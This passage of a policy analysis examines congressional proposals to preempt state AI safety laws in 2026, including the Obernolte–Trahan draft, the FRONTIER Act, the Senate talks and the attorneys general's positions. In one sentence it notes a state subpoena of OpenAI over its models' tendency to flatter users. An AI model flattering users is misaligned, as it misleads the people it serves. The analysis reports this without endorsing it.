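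The complaint about large states is more serious. Crenshaw and Richards say that the most restrictive state laws effectively bind any business that operates nationwide, and a16z argues that many of these laws impose costs on people outside the state that far outweigh the benefits within it. This is a good argument for national rules on developing models, because people in Ohio can't vote California's legislators out of office. But the benefits cross state lines too. If a report to California reveals a dangerous model, people in Ohio are also safer. a16z would have to count those benefits to show that the costs are greater.

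The leading AI companies have adapted to state lawmaking. Terms.Law (2026), drawing on a report in Politico, described in July how Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money on lobbying and rival networks of political committees to shape state AI laws rather than stop them. Anthropic wanted each state to set a higher standard. This spending makes it hard to believe that the companies can't operate under state laws, but it also supports the worry that a few state legislatures are making national policy.

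The federal government has a clear advantage on national security because it can compare a company's test results with classified intelligence, which no state can do. But states also prosecute hackers and protect their own water systems, usually without interfering with federal work. A state AI rule could interfere if, for example, it made a developer publish details of a security flaw before anyone had fixed it. Congress could forbid that kind of disclosure and leave the rest of the state's law in place.

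### Colorado and Phil Weiser

Colorado's Phil Weiser is the hardest case for the coalition because he made the argument for preemption himself. NAAG's list of signatories for the November 2025 letter doesn't include Colorado, and Weiser wrote to Congress separately. His letter is undated but quotes the coalition's November letter, so he probably wrote it at about that time.

Weiser wrote that the best federal framework "would, in most areas, preempt state authority" and let state attorneys general enforce uniform federal standards. He supported this only if the framework was "robust and protective". One of his reasons was a concern he had raised before, that state action risked creating a "patchwork quilt" of obligations, with unnecessary costs such as those that the Act in his own state, Colorado, imposed on employers who use AI in hiring. In 2019 he took a similar view of data privacy,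 calling a comprehensive federal law the "first best solution".

He still opposed the moratorium, arguing that without a federal framework, states should improve their bad laws rather than have Congress stop every state from protecting consumers. Colorado's replacement of its Act in May 2026 fits that view, but it came only after the Justice Department and xAI had sued.

Weiser's bargain would keep many enforcers and give companies one set of rules, but states would lose most of their power to respond to harms that Congress had not foreseen. That power matters because waiting for Congress can leave people unprotected. In his own letter, Weiser described recently meeting parents who lost children to suicide or overdose after the children used social media and chatbots, and who urged legislators not to wait. He left open which areas Congress should not preempt, who would judge whether the framework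 was robust enough, and what would happen if a later administration weakened it. In 2019 he cited Dodd-Frank as a model for state enforcement, but that law also preserves more protective state consumer laws.

In September 2026 Weiser signed the letter demanding a "prohibition on preemption", according to the Illinois Attorney General. On its face, that demand rules out a federal law that preempts state authority in most areas. Weiser does not appear to have explained the difference publicly.

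His closest later statement dates from 26 May 2026, when he and 43 other attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act, a House bill on children's online safety. They warned that it would broadly preempt state laws on online harms to minors, including harms from AI chatbots. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser joins coalition opposing KIDS Act* (2026) quotes him as saying that efforts to preempt state oversight of these harms "are wrong and must be stopped". This is consistent with his 2025 position, since he did not regard the bill as a serious measure to protect children, so it doesn't explain why he signed in September.

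The KIDS Act letter shows that attorneys general were still objecting to preemption between the January FCC filing and the September letter. Their opposition was still bipartisan when the subject was children. The Republican attorneys general of Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Ohio and Tennessee signed the KIDS Act letter but not the September letter.

### Middle positions

Congress could preempt only state rules on developing AI models, preempt only state rules that the federal law matches or exceeds, or preempt state AI laws for a limited time. The table shows how each approach would affect four state rules, assuming that temporary preemption covers all state AI laws.

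| State rule | Preempt only rules on development | Preempt only where the federal rule is at least as strict | Preempt for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit of large developers; no federal audit | Falls | Stays | Suspended |
| Incident report within 72 hours; federal deadline of seven days | Falls | Stays | Suspended |
| Incident report within 72 hours; federal deadline of 48 hours | Falls | Falls | Suspended |
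| Ban on chatbots' sexual roleplay with children; no federal rule | Stays | Stays | Suspended |

A single national rule makes most sense for AI development, because a company trains a model once for the whole country. The White House wants Congress to preempt state laws on AI development, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. a16z would leave states to deal with harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination.

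The line between development and use can be hard to draw. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage suicide, that is a rule about use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply and could then argue that the state was regulating development. This approach would also displace much of the binding frontier AI legislation in California, New York and Illinois, so Congress should at least wait until the federal rules are in force before displacing it.

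**Displacing state rules only where federal rules are at least as strict** gives the best protection against a weak federal law, because a federal rule weaker than a state's would not displace it. But whoever decides which rule is stricter would have a lot of power, as under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Congress could require a new comparison whenever the federal rule changed, so that a state's rule would come back into force if the agency made the federal rule weaker than the state's.

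An expiry date on preemption gives Congress a reason to check whether the federal rules are working. Roll Call reported that a safety group complained that the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which has a three-year limit, does too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". An expiry date would not solve that problem, because weak federal rules would still be the only ones on AI development for three years. By comparison, less than a year passed between California's enactment of the first frontier AI law and the Hugging Face attack.

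Temporary preemption can also become permanent. The Internet Tax Freedom Act began as a three-year measure, but Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016.

The most defensible compromise would override a state's rules on development only while an equally strict or stricter federal rule was in force, and would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rule. The attorneys general would lose little under this compromise, although the flat prohibition they asked for would rule it out. The companies might be harder to persuade, because they would have to accept a strict federal law in exchange for little more than fewer duplicate reports.

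## Do the AI proposals before Congress meet the demand?

No AI proposal before Congress in early December 2026 fully meets the attorneys general's demand. The main AI safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let state attorneys general enforce its rules on AI developers, but it would override much of the frontier AI law in California, New York and Illinois. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed a change that would keep the stricter parts of those state laws. The Senate and White House have also discussed overriding state laws but have not published any text.

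### The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a need for greater uniformity among their reasons for the draft. The two representatives also argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

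The preemption clause in section 121 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would forbid states and local governments to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any "law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The phrase "continue in effect" means the ban would also apply to existing laws. It would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

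The section has three exceptions. States would keep their laws of general applicability and common-law remedies, so the consumer-protection and negligence claims that states brought against OpenAI in October could probably have gone ahead. They would also keep laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, which should protect rules on children's chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes. Finally, they could use any powers the Act gave them.

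States' power over frontier models would depend heavily on the meaning of "deployment", which Obernolte and Trahan define as making a model available to someone outside the company for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A state could therefore regulate a model once customers had it, but not while the company was training it or testing it internally. This limit is awkward because the Hugging Face attack happened during a company's own tests. New York might keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents involving released models but lose it for unreleased ones.

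The ban is also wider than the federal rules that would replace state law. It covers any AI model, while the federal safety duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue. If a state required the developer of a small therapy chatbot to disclose its training data, the ban would probably block that law, and no federal safety rule would replace it.

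The timing is also a problem. The ban would apparently start on enactment, but the government would have up to 180 days to set up a system to receive incident reports, and the largest developers would have a year before they had to hire an outside auditor. The audit rules would also expire after three years, so they would operate for about two. But the federal safety rules and the ban would lapse together, so states could then enforce their own laws again.

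### What attorneys general could do under the June draft

The draft does much better on enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in could receive companies' incident reports and the auditors' reports, and could sue for an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The attorney general would not need to prove that residents had lost money, which would help greatly in a case about a late safety report.

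However, the Justice Department could block or pause state cases by suing. If it sued a developer first, no state could sue that developer over the same violations until the federal case ended. If a state sued first and the department then sued, the court would have to pause the overlapping parts of the state's case. The state could resume them only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

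This is worse for states than the junk-email law, which stops them from filing after the federal government but doesn't pause cases they have already filed. An administration that disliked a state's lawsuit could file its own and then pursue it slowly. The Commerce Department would also write the rules for opting in, so a reluctant department might delay state enforcement without going to court. States would get less than the "full authority" the attorneys general asked for in September, but those with no frontier AI law would still gain a substantial new power.

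### Objections to the draft's preemption clause

On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, warning that it would hamstring state legislatures while AI was advancing quickly. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Opposition to preemption still crossed party lines at the state level a few months before the attorneys general divided by party over the September letter.

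Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore and other legislators warned Trahan that a federal framework could severely weaken her state's consumer protections, including data privacy laws. The exception for general laws makes that unlikely for a privacy statute that applies to every business. The worry would be more realistic for a privacy rule specifically about how companies train AI.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objected more carefully, calling the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judging it harmful on balance because of its "sweeping" preemption of state laws. That judgment depends on how much one values the state laws the draft would suspend. It is supported by the fact that the preemption covers every model while the draft's duties cover only the largest ones. The sponsors could fix this mismatch without giving up a national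 standard for frontier developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors narrowed the clause. On 23 July they introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for anyone who deploys or uses AI, protections for minors, and rules on the AI they buy and use themselves.

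This would leave most state AI laws alone, including most of those the attorneys general defended in 2025. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. Those are the three frontier laws the attorneys general cited two months later in the September letter.

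The word "new" could lead to disputes. California could argue that SB 53 imposes nothing new because it took effect in January 2026. A developer would respond that the sponsor's summary names SB 53 as a target. Courts give such summaries much less weight than the statute's own words, so Congress should say plainly whether it means to displace laws already in force.

The clause could also leave a gap in auditing. Under the bill, a developer would need an annual outside audit only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Suppose a frontier developer had $600 million in revenue last year but had spent $800 million on development over those 36 months. Illinois would require a yearly audit because the company's revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal law would not require one, and it might stop Illinois from doing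 so. A federal official could raise the thresholds by regulation, which would put more companies in the same position.

Attorneys general who opted in could enforce the rules on transparency, reporting and verification, again with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. They would also receive the annual audit reports. The bill would separately let the Commerce Department suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Trahan's office mentions no role for states in enforcing the suspension orders.

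States would also lose a direct warning under the FRONTIER Act. The June draft required an auditor that found a developer's violation had created an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Justice Department and every participating state attorney general within seven days. The FRONTIER Act would require the auditor to report such a risk within 72 hours, but to the Commerce Secretary rather than the states. Reporting to the Secretary is a sensible way to get an emergency order quickly, and Congress could easily require that the states get a copy.

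In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" and contrasted them with state-by-state rules. According to a release carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had been concerned about the June draft, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and singled out its "narrower preemption", though Purser still wanted some improvements.

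When the attorneys general wrote to Congress in September, a bipartisan bill already included mandatory transparency, licensed evaluators and state enforcement. It did not include everything they asked for, and preemption was one of the clearest remaining differences. Their letter would have been more useful to the sponsors if it had named the bill and proposed new wording for section 9.

### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

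On 19 November Trahan published a new summary calling for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people more. California's Rob Bonta had asked for something close to this a year earlier.

The table shows how the three approaches would apply to some state rules, assuming a federal incident deadline of 15 days, as in the June draft.

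| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports | Suspended for incidents before deployment | Probably falls | Stays |
| Illinois's yearly outside audit | Probably suspended, at least for work before deployment | Probably falls | Stays where it is stricter |
| Disclosure of training data for a small therapy chatbot (hypothetical) | Suspended | Stays | Stays |
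| Ban on chatbots' sexual roleplay with children | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| General consumer-protection statute | Stays | Stays | Stays |

A federal floor would still fall short of the flat prohibition the attorneys general requested, because it would displace weaker state rules. But a weaker state rule seldom protects anyone the federal rule doesn't, unless it covers more companies or lets more people sue.

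As under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the hard part would be deciding which state laws are more protective. Illinois's 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day federal one, but its yearly audits are looser than the continuing assessment that the FRONTIER Act would require of the very largest developers. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, Illinois might lose its deadline because its audits are looser. Comparing them rule by rule would avoid that. California's deadline is also 15 days, so Congress would have to say whether a state rule that matches the federal one stays in force.

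Trahan's summary is also only a proposal for new wording, which the House has not voted on. Peters had praised the July version for replacing a patchwork of state laws, and a federal floor would give up part of that advantage. Republicans who supported the bill mainly to get one national standard may want something in return.

### The Senate negotiations

Three senators were working on a separate bill when the attorneys general wrote their letter: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report of 11 September that their bill would override state AI laws. Thune received the letter asking him to prohibit preemption less than two weeks after news broke that he was negotiating a bill containing it.

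The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks described these terms, which were provisional. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

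The proposal could give the attorneys general much of what they wanted at the federal level. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. But the proposal would not meet their demand on state laws, and the reported terms include no role for state attorneys general. Without the power to enforce the duty of care, they would lose state authority and get no federal authority in exchange.

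Which state laws would survive depends on wording that the senators had not published by mid-September and do not appear to have published since. Cruz's committee cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, and he said in September that it might hold one later.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was "committed" to developing a federal standard in March, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). In October she released her own framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. On the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. Private lawsuits would be another way to hold companies to account, but they would not replace an attorney general's power to act before anyone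 could prove an injury.

### The White House talks on child safety

In June the White House was negotiating a deal to override some state AI laws in return for supporting technology bills that many members of Congress wanted, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), which relied on reporting by Axios. One of those bills, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require online platforms to protect minors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the talks.

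As of 12 June there was no agreement, no text and no public definition of which state laws would be preempted. No deal seems to have followed by early December. The best guide to the administration's aims is its March list of recommendations. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted preemption, but also wanted states to keep enforcing general laws, including child protection, consumer protection and fraud laws, and to keep their zoning power over AI infrastructure.

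An investigation that began the same week shows how uncertain those seemingly generous exceptions could be. On 12 June New York's Letitia James, acting for a coalition of attorneys general, subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on advertising, health data, minors and its models' tendency to flatter users. Advertising is an ordinary consumer-protection subject, but flattery is partly a product of how a company trains its model, so OpenAI could argue that a broad preemption clause barred states from investigating it. Tech Times warned that Congress could make its assurances about consumer protection meaningless by treating any investigation of a model's behaviour as a state AI rule.

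The trade also looked unlikely to persuade attorneys general. In May, 44 of them had opposed a different bill, the KIDS Act, over preemption. Attorneys general who objected to preemption in a child-safety bill would have little reason to accept wider preemption in exchange for one.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated its own confidential AI bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would override some state laws, so it does not meet the attorneys general's request to prohibit preemption. After safety advocates criticised the bill as weaker than the main one before Congress, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, The Next Web reported that month.

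Anthropic's promise to rewrite the clause is welcome, but a more precise clause could displace either more state law or less. The company's draft also matters only if a legislator adopts it.

### What attorneys general have said about the bills

Attorneys general do not appear to have responded jointly to the June draft, the FRONTIER Act, the Senate talks or Anthropic's bill. Their letter on the KIDS Act is the clearest exception to their silence on particular bills in 2026. The enforcement powers in the House bills may have made some of them less eager to object. They may also have seen no need to oppose bills that were not advancing.

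The House bills were moving slowly. On 1 September Trahan urged the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the FRONTIER Act, calling existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

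In June, Axios predicted that if Democrats won the House in the midterm elections, their own framework, rather than Trahan's bipartisan deal, would probably become the basis for federal law. Democrats won the House, but at the end of November Broadband Breakfast still described the FRONTIER Act as the leading bill and said its text was being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. So far, Democrats seem to be changing the bipartisan bill more than replacing it.

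Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan could then add a federal floor to the text, and the attorneys general could ask for clearer enforcement powers before the new House begins work on it. A Democratic majority can pass such a bill in the House, but the Senate would still have to agree, as would the president unless Congress could override a veto.
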